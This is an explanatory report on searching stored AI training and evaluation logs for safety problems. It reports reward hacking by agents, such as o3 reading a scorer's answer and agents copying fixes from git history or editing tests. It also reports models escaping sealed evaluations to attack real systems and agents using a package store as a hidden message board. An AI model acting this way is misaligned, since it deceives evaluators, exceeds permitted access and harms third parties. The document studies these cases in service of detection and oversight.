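# Finding safety problems in AI training and evaluation records that already exist

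## How recorded behaviour can go unseen

In November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1, OpenAI counted how often ChatGPT used the word "goblin" and found a rise of 175%, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). ChatGPT's answers were already in the company's records, but nobody had a reason to count the word until a safety researcher who had seen it a few times asked for the number.

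Companies that develop AI models keep many records as they train, test and sell them. Here, "telemetry" means all of these records: metrics, rewards, saved copies of the model, records of tests and conversations with users. Developers keep telemetry mostly for narrow purposes, such as checking that a training run is working properly or producing a benchmark score, but it can also contain evidence of a safety problem that nobody was looking for at the time.

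Retrospective review means going back to such records with a question that came up later. The reviewer has to turn that question into a hypothesis specific enough to test with a search or a measurement. For example, a few lines of code can test the hypothesis that the model uses the word "goblin" more often than its predecessor did, but "the model has become odd" is too vague to search for.

### What a lab records

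A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then adjust it, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a numerical reward for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Each stage produces its own records, as do testing and everyday use.

| Kind of telemetry | What it contains |
| --- | --- |
| Training metrics | The settings of a run, and its loss (prediction error) or average reward at each logged step |
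| Rollouts | Single attempts at a task during reinforcement learning, each with its prompt, response and reward |
| Preference data | Pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one a rater or user preferred |
| Checkpoints | Copies of the model's weights from successive points in training |
| Evaluation transcripts | The full record of a test run: instructions, outputs, tool calls and, where kept, the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts) |
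| Production conversations | Users' messages, the model's replies, and feedback such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings |

Training metrics are the most compact of these. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gathered 682 public training runs to test whether language models could forecast the course of a run from its first fifth. The log of each curated run had to include a configuration (such as learning rate, batch size and model size), a curve with enough points, and either the training code or a description of the experiment.

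In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026) had a model answer each prompt 16 times and a checker mark every answer right or wrong. Each saved rollout holds the prompt, the answer, its reward, the average likelihood the model gave to the words of its own answer, the share of answers to that prompt that passed, and the training step. One public recipe, for the Nemotron 3 Ultra model, takes 512 prompts with 16 answers each over 178 steps, which makes about 1.46 million rollouts. Developers ordinarily discard rollouts, as Tiwari and colleagues point out, although generating them accounted for 87% of the energy used in one model's final stage of training. The researchers wanted to reuse rollouts to train smaller models, but a safety reviewer would want the same fields.

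Outsiders rarely see checkpoints or preference data from a commercial lab. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open model, is an exception. Its developers released the preference pairs and a checkpoint for each stage of post-training, so anyone can trace a behaviour from one stage to the next.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide an evaluation transcript into three parts. The inputs are everything the agent (a model that uses tools and takes many steps on its own) receives before it acts. The execution is the loop of reasoning, tool calls and results. The outputs are the final submission and its grading. A benchmark usually reduces all this to pass or fail. Even a lab that keeps its transcripts may find the inputs hard to reconstruct, because the benchmark, the software around the model and the model's provider can each add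 instructions.

Developers can also use records from everyday use in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among the data the company checks when it tests a new model on a small group of users. OpenAI also used the thumbs ratings as a reward signal in an April 2025 update. A skew in such ratings can therefore affect both the model and the numbers developers use to judge it.

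Archives of training and evaluation records can be too large for anyone to read. For a 2026 assessment of security incidents, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched roughly 481 million transcripts from evaluations, reinforcement learning environments and the logs of subagents (model instances that work on parts of a larger task).

### The problems and the vocabulary of search

Three problems recur in old records. Reward hacking is scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the task or the grader instead of doing what the designers intended. For example, an agent that cannot fix a program may edit the tests so that they pass. METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported such attempts in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true or good for them, as when a model praises a business plan that will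 plainly lose money. Memorization is storing training text closely enough to reproduce it or to answer a test from memory. When OpenAI explained why it had dropped the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, it reported that for some tasks every leading model it tried could reproduce the original human bug fix or exact details of the problem statement.

Even with definitions like these, some transcripts are hard to classify. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, applies a stricter rule and counts an attempt at reward hacking only if the agent carries out the action and its commands show the purpose, for instance by editing the program that collects the measurements. The agent's stated reasoning can support a finding but isn't required, because models differ greatly in how much reasoning they reveal. The rule excluded eleven borderline cases, so a looser one would have produced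 a different count from the same transcripts.

A scanner is any automated method that flags a pattern in transcripts. It can be a simple keyword match or an AI judge, which is a language model that reads a transcript and labels or scores it against written criteria. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, show why one might need an AI judge. Agents had done unexpectedly badly on a set of cybersecurity puzzles, so the team read some transcripts and found that the agents were declining steps as too dangerous. A keyword scanner for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few of these refusals but missed others, because the models refused in many different words and sometimes drifted away from the task without saying so. The team then wrote criteria for an AI judge with four grades, from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal.

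The prevalence of a behaviour is the share of all records that contain it. A scanner's precision is the share of flagged records that contain the behaviour, and its recall is the share of records containing the behaviour that it flags. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain cheating, the prevalence is 1%. If a scanner flags 200 of those 10,000 transcripts and 80 of the flagged ones contain cheating, its precision is 40% and its recall is 80%. Reviewers can estimate precision by reading the flagged transcripts. Estimating recall takes more work because the 20 missed cases are among the 9,800 transcripts the scanner did not flag. Dubois and colleagues advise reading a sample of those too.

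### Five reasons a recorded problem stays unseen

The simplest reason recorded behaviour goes unseen is that nobody looked for it. Suppose a lab has stored transcripts from a year of coding evaluations, and in some of them the agent deleted a failing test just before submitting its work. A search for the delete command would find these deletions in minutes, but the team has only ever looked at the pass rate.

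A probable real case is the subject of Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Through a technical error, the reward function had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview. That makes the written reasoning less trustworthy as evidence, since training may have taught the model to write reasoning that looks good. The error had already affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, argues that checking 100 random samples of what the reward function received would likely have caught it, provided the person checking knew that exposed reasoning was a fault. The proviso matters a good deal. Around eight of the 100 samples would have contained the error, and a reader without the question could have looked straight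 at all eight. (Redwood is guessing about Anthropic's internal process from outside, as it admits.)

Sometimes people ask about a problem but have no measure for it. For example, a team may worry that its model flatters users, but its release dashboard has twenty numbers for areas such as mathematics, coding and harmful requests, and none for flattery. Each new version passes without anyone learning whether the problem has grown. The team could use stored conversations to measure flattery once somebody writes criteria for it and checks that a scanner can apply them.

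Even when a behaviour is measured, an average can hide the pattern. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful test requests, which looks like a good result with a little noise. Splitting the same records by language shows that the model refuses every request except those in Welsh, which make up 2% of the test and which it never refuses.

Kirgis and colleagues found faults, such as ambiguous instructions or database errors, in 25 of the 50 tasks in a benchmark where agents act as airline customer service staff. They looked for tasks that almost no agent solved and that stronger agents failed relatively more often, then read the transcripts. Across 13 models, the average chance of solving a task five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when the faulty tasks were removed. The original score combined failures caused by the agents with failures caused by the benchmark, and no one could tell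 them apart from the score alone.

People can also notice a problem and give it too little weight. Suppose a rater writes in a comment box that the model seems to agree with whatever she says, and three colleagues write much the same. At the release meeting, the team weighs their comments against a two-point rise in the user satisfaction score and goes with the score. The raters had already described the problem in plain words, so a better scanner would have changed little unless somebody had the authority to act on what it found.

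Finally, the records may lack the needed detail. For example, a lab may suspect that its model recognized certain tests as tests and behaved better in them. If the lab deleted the chain of thought to save storage, it has only the final answers, which look the same whether or not the model recognized the tests. Kirgis and colleagues mention a common version of this gap, in which the records omit the full instructions the agent received. A reader needs those instructions to decide whether the agent was reward hacking, because an action that breaks one task's rules may be allowed in another.

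Numerical logs have the same weakness. Zhao and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 cut forecasting error by 65% on smooth, well-logged loss curves, compared with repeating the last observed value, but by 31% on public runs with sparse logs. The public runs were also more varied, so sparse logging may not explain the whole difference. No method they tried reliably predicted which runs would fail.

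Of these five reasons, only "nobody asked" is strictly a missing hypothesis. A team with a question and no measure has to build the measure, and a lab that never recorded the detail has to change its logging and wait for new data. A lab that let a satisfaction score outweigh comments has to change how it makes decisions. A problem hidden by an average is a borderline case, since somebody has to think of splitting the results by language to find it.

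One episode can have several causes. Before the April 2025 update, OpenAI had discussed sycophancy for some time but had no pre-release evaluation that tracked it, and it launched the model even though some expert testers felt it was slightly off. For each case, later sections name all of these five reasons that apply.

### A precedent from radio astronomy

Astronomers found the first fast radio burst in data they had already searched for pulsars, which are spinning stars whose radio pulses repeat at regular intervals. The data came from a survey of the Magellanic Clouds, two nearby galaxies, by the Parkes telescope in Australia. In *A bright millisecond radio burst of extragalactic origin*, Lorimer, Bailes and colleagues (2007) describe searching the recordings again for single bright pulses whose lower frequencies arrived later than their higher ones, as happens when a signal crosses ionized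 gas in space. They found one from 2001 that lasted less than five milliseconds and apparently came from far beyond our galaxy. Searching for regular repetition could not reveal an event that happened once. Lorimer, McLaughlin and Bailes (2024) add in *The discovery and significance of fast radio bursts* that the burst was so bright in one of the telescope's beams that software had wrongly marked it as interference.

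The 2007 search covered delays only up to 500 in the units astronomers use. Zhang, Hobbs and colleagues (2019), in *A new fast radio burst in the datasets containing the Lorimer burst*, extended it to 5,000 and found a second burst at 1,187. Sengar, Vleeschower and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Extragalactic Pulsars in the Parkes Archival Data*, returned to the original search for pulsars. They applied better methods for finding faint, slow ones to this survey and a later one of the same galaxies, and found six more.

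## Reward hacking found in stored evaluation transcripts

Evaluators of AI agents have found reward hacking in old transcripts by changing what they searched for. Astronomers found new signals in the Parkes recordings the same way. The evaluators usually went back to the transcripts because they doubted whether an agent that passed a test had really done the task.

A benchmark score doesn't show how an agent passed or failed. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent gets a description of a real past bug in an open-source software library and edits the code, and the grader then runs a set of tests. Suppose one agent traces the fault and repairs it, while another finds the repair that the library's maintainers wrote years ago and copies it. Both runs pass, and the edited files may be identical, so only the commands in the transcripts distinguish them. Scores can also miss differences between failures.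 Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent that makes a small syntax error and an agent that deletes a whole branch of the project both score zero.

### From METR's report to the git loophole

METR had tested its tasks on people and models to make them hard to cheat on, but OpenAI's o3 model cheated anyway. In one task, it had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program searched the running scorer for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned that answer. It also switched off the synchronization that the scorer needed to time the program.

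METR found reward hacking in two ways. RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, has open-ended scores, so staff inspected runs with implausibly high ones. This exposed cheating in three groups of tasks. Staff then read every o3 run in those groups and found far more cheating, because many attempts had failed and so hadn't produced high scores. Looking for high scores mostly doesn't work on HCAST, METR's set of software tasks, because scores there stop at 1 and a successful cheat looks like any other pass. For HCAST, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the outputs and flag suspicious runs for people to check. METR counted reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST and in all of its runs on one RE-Bench task. It suspects that reward hacking was more common on RE-Bench partly because o3 could read the whole scoring function there.

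METR could not search some of the evidence itself, because OpenAI held o3's chain of thought. METR wrote a classifier, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 past METR queries, then sent back the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 picked at random from the rest. The reasoning in the highest-scoring cases did concern reward hacking, but 10 random cases are too few to show how much the classifier missed.

SWE-bench Verified sets a software project back to the moment before a bug was fixed, but the copy that agents received still contained later commits, which are changes saved in git, the program most projects use to keep their history. In 2025, Kahn, Kreuk and others reported that agents were reading these commits, in an issue on the benchmark's GitHub page that Kirgis and colleagues cite. An agent could search the log for the bug, open the commit that fixed it and copy the change.

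Members of the SWE-bench team said in a Hacker News discussion that they had written code to remove the later history and believed it worked. They had also read many transcripts without noticing the problem, and their explanation was that only the more recent models used the loophole, and rarely. Two of the five reasons from the previous section therefore apply. Nobody was looking for the loophole because the team thought it was closed, and a handful of runs made no visible difference to an average.

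One team member wrote that the fault had affected very few existing agents, and only a small share of those agents' runs. Another participant objected, quoting the issue thread, that the people who looked had done only a quick preliminary search and had no automatic way to check stored transcripts. Nobody in the discussion gave a measured rate. Outsiders could look for themselves, because the SWE-bench repository hosts the transcripts of leaderboard entries. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) cites this in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025) as a reason to publish transcripts.

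*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) gives better figures, for newer models. It reports that the multilingual version of SWE-bench still had the fault in every language except Python. Removing the later commits lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.7 by 8.0 percentage points, Kimi 2.6 by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash by 2.0. None of the eight models scored higher without them.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (2026), Jain, at the coding company Cursor, had an AI judge audit 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro at its highest effort setting. The judge, which could not see which runs had passed, concluded that in 63% of the successful runs the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. The agent took the fix from the public web in 57% of all transcripts and from git history in 9%. When Cursor blocked both sources, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score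 of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while that of the older Claude Opus 4.6 fell by less than a point.

The audit suggests that Opus 4.8 depended on cheating much more than the rerun does. If it had needed the retrieved fix in 63% of its successes, closing the routes should have lowered its score by about 55 points, but the score fell by only 14. So it could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those tasks unaided, and striking out every run with a look-up would have lowered the score far too much. Some of the 14-point drop may not reflect cheating either, since cutting off the web also removes documentation. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a narrower comparison for SWE-bench Pro that removes only the later history and leaves the working files unchanged. If an agent did not rely on that history, its score should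 change no more than it normally does between runs.

### CAISI's search of its historical logs

For its own search, CAISI reviewed transcripts from its earlier tests of what models could do. It says the search was prompted by findings that included METR's, the git loophole, and a result from the evaluation company Scale AI. Scale AI had caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and their performance dropped by about 15% when Scale AI blocked their access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many of the benchmarks.

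Hamin and Edelman, who published the results as *Cheating on AI agent evaluations* in December 2025, define cheating as any solution that exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it. They divide cheating into solution contamination, where the agent gets information that gives away the answer, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. An agent can cheat in either way without breaking a stated rule. This definition is sensible because CAISI's instructions had gaps. For example, CAISI had never told agents not to look up walkthroughs for its hacking puzzles.

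CAISI began with AI judges designed to flag too much, because people can discard false alarms but may never see what a judge misses. One simple criterion flagged any internet search, and another flagged any successful solution that differed from the expected one. Staff read the flagged passages, refined the criteria and kept their own labels to check later versions. Several models judged each transcript independently, and where they disagreed, staff looked for an unclear rule to rewrite. The final system still combines scores from several judges.

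The judges also needed information that the transcripts did not contain. They often could not determine whether an agent had passed, so CAISI gave them the result. On the hacking puzzles, they repeatedly misclassified legitimate solutions as cheating because puzzle designers hide the answers in many different ways. They became much more reliable once CAISI supplied the official write-ups. CAISI also supplied the official patches for SWE-bench Verified, and gave the judges examples for each benchmark of what to count and what to ignore. People checked every successful case that CAISI reported.

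| Benchmark | What the agents did | Models, with cases where given | Share of logs (lower bound) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench, 40 hacking puzzles | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | GPT-5 (3), o3 (1) | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Read a newer version of the code | o3 (2) | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Passed the tests without a real fix | o4-mini (5) | 0.2% |
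| CVE-Bench, internal version, 15 tasks | Caused the required damage without using the intended vulnerability | Claude Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1, GPT-4o | 4.8% |

The percentages combine models that behaved differently. Five models each attempted the SWE-bench Verified tasks once, for a total of 2,490 runs. All five cases of reward hacking came from o4-mini, so the rate is 0.2% across all runs but 1% for o4-mini alone. In one case, o4-mini was supposed to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, and it commented out the check instead. The CVE-Bench cases were concentrated in a few tasks, where several models found the same loopholes. This suggests that the problem lay more in the tasks than in any one model.

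CAISI also looked for the git loophole. Claude Opus 4 had opened later commits in some runs, but never the one containing the official fix. Agents had instead found fixes online, using the internet access CAISI had left on so that they could install software. In the two o3 cases, the agent found the fix by reading the current version of the library.

GPT-4o's place in the table is surprising because the model dates from May 2024. CVE-Bench asks an agent to attack a server through a specified vulnerability, and the scorer checks for the resulting damage. In one task, the agent had to craft a request that would send the server into an endless loop. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding, and the scorer recorded a success. Perhaps GPT-4o wasn't attempting a shortcut and was just using the crudest way to disable a server, which the instructions did not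 forbid. The score was wrong either way. The SWE-bench team's impression that only newer models exploit loopholes fits the Cybench results, where only GPT-5 and o3 succeeded, but it doesn't fit this CVE-Bench result. A lab that searched only the logs of its latest models would have missed this case.

Failed attempts were far more common than successes. All 14 models in CAISI's Cybench comparison tried at least once to guess the secret string that proves a puzzle solved, some of them in most of their attempts, and no guess ever worked. On CVE-Bench, seven models edited their own copy of the server's source code to make it easier to attack, which had no effect on the real server. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini edited the tests in eight tasks and the other four models did so in one or two each. The grader restores the original tests before scoring, so this achieved nothing. METR had also found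 most of its RE-Bench cases only after it stopped filtering for high scores. Failed attempts don't inflate a benchmark, but they are evidence of what an agent will try, and a reviewer who starts from the passes won't see them. (Some are hard to classify. A wild guess at a secret string may be closer to desperation than to cheating.)

CAISI had not noticed the reward hacking earlier because nobody had looked for it and because rates well under 1% don't show up in an average. After the search, CAISI removed internet access from its coding evaluations and limited access in its cybersecurity tests to package installation and a list of approved sites. It also learned from transcripts published by other evaluators that they had been running SWE-bench Verified without internet access all along. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify whether to allow access.

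### Scores that were too low

Reward hacking raises scores, while other faults recorded in the same transcripts lower them. A reviewer who searches only for cheating will therefore only correct scores downward.

In *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations by Analysing Transcripts* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute checked 6,390 transcripts for anything that made its results unrepresentative. The transcripts came from nine unnamed models, which each made ten attempts at each of 71 private hacking puzzles. The most serious fault showed up in a simple count of the messages in each transcript. Around 30% of one model's transcripts ran to roughly 800 messages, and nearly all of the model's messages in them were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model mostly typed these refusals into the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The pass rate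 had counted the refusals as failures to solve the puzzle.

Other models gave up less openly. They summarized their progress, asked the user for help or declared the task impossible, and then stopped using their tools. The newest models almost never did this. The study suggests that some scores were too low, but UK AISI can't tell how many more puzzles any of the models would have solved if they had kept trying. The refusals went unnoticed because an average combined them with genuine failures and nobody measured them separately.

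The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a 2025 project by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, found errors that raised agents' scores and others that lowered them. According to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026), the project covered 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks and searched them with a transcript analysis tool called Docent. It found a bug that leaked benchmark data to an agent on tau-Bench, a customer service test. Kirgis and colleagues add that web-browsing agents in the project found the benchmark's own dataset online and copied the answers. Other agents lost accuracy because the benchmark's instructions were to abstain in some cases, while the software around the model pushed them to return as much as possible. The logs also showed customer service agents refunding or charging more than double the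 correct amount, an error that matters to a business well beyond its effect on accuracy.

Kirgis and colleagues also collect cases where faulty grading made models seem less capable than they were. A scoring bug in HCAST led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, the grader required numbers to match too exactly, which led to a 17% underestimate of Claude Opus 4.5.

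Their own May 2026 study of tau-Bench Airline made the largest upward correction, doubling the average score, as the previous section described. Of the 25 faulty tasks, nine had an answer key that contradicted the airline's written policy, eight gave ambiguous instructions and eight had database or grading errors. The two averages imply that agents had solved only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks on all five attempts, so those tasks added almost nothing to the original score.

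That figure should be read with care because the method favours upward corrections. The researchers began with tasks that almost every agent failed and instructed the AI judges to stop if a run had passed, so they could not find tasks whose answer keys wrongly accepted bad work. The list of faulty tasks is also partly a matter of judgement. A team at Amazon had checked the same 50 tasks by hand, and the two teams agreed on 41. The AI judges found nearly all the tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered faulty (a recall of 92% for GPT-5 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.5), but they also flagged many that the researchers considered sound (a precision of 66% and 73%). People checked each task afterwards, so the false alarms took time to review but did not affect the result.

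SWE-bench Verified scores need correcting in both directions. When OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed, it found that at least 59.4% of them, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject working solutions. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of the software libraries reviewed patches from stored runs by the research organization Epoch AI. Kirgis and colleagues report its finding that nearly half of the passing solutions were unfit to merge, often because of code quality or house style. Correcting the faulty tests would therefore raise the measured rate at which agents fix bugs, but that rate would still be a poor guide to how much of their work a maintainer would accept.

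### Whether the logs are worth reading

Kirgis and colleagues consider three objections to reading transcripts. One is that evaluators should instead build benchmarks that can't be cheated, so that a pass would show the agent had solved the task as intended. They reply that even careful designers can't foresee every shortcut, and the git loophole supports this. The SWE-bench team had tried to remove the later commits, but a year later the multilingual version still contained them because the cleaning code covered only Python.

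Newer experiments partly support the objection. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) ran three models on tasks with the later history removed, and in some conditions they also cut off the network. On the multilingual SWE-bench, a panel of three AI judges still found attempted shortcuts in 58.7% to 91.0% of the offline runs. Between 24% and 34% of the runs contained a successful one, since an agent can still reproduce a fix memorized in training. But the panel also examined DeepSWE, whose tasks are original rather than old bugs with published fixes, and two of the three models had no successful shortcuts on it when offline. Better design was mostly enough to prevent successful shortcuts by those two models, though the researchers needed the transcripts to establish this because more than half of the runs still contained attempts.

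A second objection is that outcomes are what matter. An agent that finds the answer in the project's history has been resourceful, and an employer might be delighted. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) defends an agent that did this, arguing that a developer with the same task would look there too, and blames the benchmark for supplying the answer. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave in use. This seems right, because a newly discovered bug has no future commit for the agent to copy when somebody needs it fixed. The score can therefore be thrown out even if the agent did nothing wrong.

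Their reply is less convincing as an argument for reading logs specifically. They want to know whether an agent would still succeed if the setting changed slightly, and the direct way to find out is to make the change and rerun the test, as Cursor did. Logs are useful for deciding which change to try. They are also the only place to find behavior that doesn't affect the outcome, such as when an agent considers deceiving the evaluator and then answers honestly.

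Rerunning an evaluation with different instructions can also distinguish behaviours that produce similar scores. Ludwig and colleagues added a paragraph telling agents to construct the solution themselves, and attempted shortcuts on the multilingual benchmark fell to between 9.4% and 14.2% of runs. METR had tried something similar with o3 on one RE-Bench task, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs even when told not to. The agents that Ludwig and colleagues tested seem mostly to have been taking shortcuts that nobody had ruled out. That explanation does not fit o3, which also answered "no" all ten times METR asked whether one of its plans matched what the user wanted.

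The last objection is that log analysis shares the weaknesses of the benchmarks it checks, since it relies on elaborate criteria and fallible AI judges that must themselves be evaluated, and that the money might be better spent on more test runs. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, and that a few passes through a judge cost less than new runs. They are probably right about cost. UK AISI paid about £30 to scan 90 of its longest transcripts for one type of statement, so scanning all 6,390 the same way would cost roughly £2,100 at most. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Ludwig and colleagues report that their judges agreed with human readers on 87.8% of decisions about attempted shortcuts and 82.3% about successful ones. Mohl and colleagues got much weaker results when they tested general-purpose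 scanners across several benchmarks.

### Missed cases and uneven samples

Mohl and colleagues wrote scanners for four kinds of benchmark fault and compared their results with human labels. One of the four covers most of what CAISI calls solution contamination, where the agent reaches the answer by a route the designers did not intend. GPT-5.4 found 70% of the transcripts with this fault, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 42%. At least one of the two models flagged 75% of them, but also a fifth of the sound transcripts. These figures may overstate the scanners' accuracy, since the human readers could see the scanners' verdicts before giving their own. The scanners did find agents copying fixes from the git history of SWE-bench Verified, months after the benchmark's developers had issued a repair.

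CAISI tailored its judges to each benchmark and gave them the known solutions, so they may well have done better. But it published no recall, which is why its percentages are lower bounds. METR could roughly estimate how much it was missing because it ran both of its methods, an AI judge and a search for high scores, on the same RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both methods found the same two cases of reward hacking. The judge also found two others, and the search found one other. If the two methods miss cases independently, these numbers suggest about six cases in all, one of which neither method found. With so few cases this is barely an estimate, and both methods could easily miss subtle cheating that produces an ordinary score.

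Measuring recall properly requires reading many transcripts. Mohl and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate needs about 100 confirmed cases, which means reading around 1,000 transcripts if one in ten contains the fault. At the 0.3% rate that CAISI found on Cybench, it would mean reading more than 30,000. CAISI found four cases on Cybench, which implies that it had well under 2,000 logs for that benchmark, too few to supply enough natural examples. Evaluators can plant artificial cases instead, as Mohl and colleagues did while developing their scanners, though a scanner that catches planted cheating may still miss cheating that occurs naturally.

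Uneven sampling would make CAISI's counts hard to interpret even if its scanner were perfect. CAISI had collected the logs for other purposes, so it had run some models on a benchmark many more times than others. If a model cheats in 1% of its runs, the chance of seeing no cheating is 67% in 40 runs but under 1% in 498 runs. A zero in CAISI's results can mean that a model doesn't cheat, or that CAISI seldom tested it. The counts also depend on the test settings, since a model without internet access can't look up a walkthrough. CAISI therefore warns against reading its counts as an absolute claim about any model.

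A single confirmed case shows that a loophole exists and that an agent has used it, which is enough information for an evaluator to close it. Ranking models by how often they cheat requires equal numbers of runs under the same conditions, and measuring how many points a loophole added requires rerunning the evaluation with the loophole closed.

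## Searches of old records after the 2026 security incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic searched its old logs to find out whether its models had broken into anyone's computers. CAISI has also reviewed its old logs, to determine which benchmark scores it could trust.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a sealed environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic got the idea from this disclosure to check whether its own models had done anything like this, which it could do because it had run similar evaluations and kept the transcripts.

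### Three incidents in a day

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs. Staff began the review on Thursday, July 23, and found transcripts that day in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By Friday, staff had identified three incidents in which a Claude model had gained access to a real organization's systems. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500.

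All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude in the instructions that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the exercises, had left a connection open. In four of the runs, Claude attacked the same organization, whose website had the same name as the fictional target. The earliest incidents dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed them, nor had the two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach.

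Nobody had checked because, as with the git loophole, the people running the tests believed the route was closed. The evidence was clear. In all four runs against the same organization, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning, correctly, that the system was real. In another run, the model wrote early on that its plan would be a real attack if this were the real internet, but then went back to concluding that it was in a simulation.

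Sampling made a chance discovery less likely. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations live but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. It doesn't give the sample size. A random sample of one in ten of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 47% chance of including at least one of the six, and a sample of one in a hundred would have had about a 6% chance. The review would also have had to treat internet access as a fault, as was true for Redwood Research's 100 samples.

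The transcripts had been in storage for about three months when the lab used them to answer a specific question in a day. This is good evidence that a lab with searchable records can answer such a question quickly. But the question came from OpenAI's disclosure, so the case doesn't show that the lab would have thought of it independently. It also doesn't show how often such searches succeed, because companies that find nothing have less reason to publish.

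Anthropic searched for any sign that Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. This was a good choice because it covered both ways that models had got out. OpenAI's models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw, while Claude had used a connection that somebody left open. A search only for agents hacking their way out would have missed all three incidents involving Claude.

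### Warning signs in OpenAI's records

OpenAI published its account of the incident on August 26, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. Some of the warning signs listed in the account had reached OpenAI's staff weeks earlier, so the company had less need of an outside hint.

In many of these training and evaluation runs, the agents had no direct internet connection but could install software from an internal package store. In May, during training, agents that were stuck on tasks with missing files began leaving notes for one another in the store. By May 26 they had also found a way to reach the internet through it. Around the same time, an internal team noticed both an agent using this message board and instances of forbidden internet access. On June 27 a security alert led responders to an evaluation whose agents were using the store as a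 message board. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity brought the store down. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI closed the routes it had found and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. On July 11 agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

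Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several signs. In May and June, people saw some of these signs but gave them too little weight, or didn't pass them on to the people who later needed them. A better scanner would not have helped much with those signs. OpenAI missed other signs until after the incident, when it went back to its training records.

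For that review, OpenAI adjusted its latest monitoring methods to catch more of the behaviour seen in the incident, then used them on millions of past rollouts, covering the chain of thought, actions and final outputs. Cheating had become more common as training went on in the runs that contributed to the model most responsible for the incident. Probing of the surrounding computer systems had also become more common, though OpenAI measured this over only part of one run.

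Two of the rollouts show how training could encourage this. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but its interface had no way to set one. It gave itself administrator rights on the machine and changed the time from there. It also received a positive reward, so a reviewer who looked only at rewards would have counted both rollouts as successes.

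During the training run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. A team that tracked only the overall rate would have missed this increase. Grading the messages by severity as well as counting them would have revealed it.

The evidence doesn't establish that these trends predicted the break-in. OpenAI chose the training runs because they had contributed to a model that attacked somebody, and it tuned its monitors with that attack in mind. Its account doesn't compare them with runs that produced better-behaved models. Probing may rise in most long training runs as agents become more capable, in which case the rise would have been a poor warning sign. The records do show that agents were behaving this way, and that training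 sometimes rewarded them for it, before the July evaluations began.

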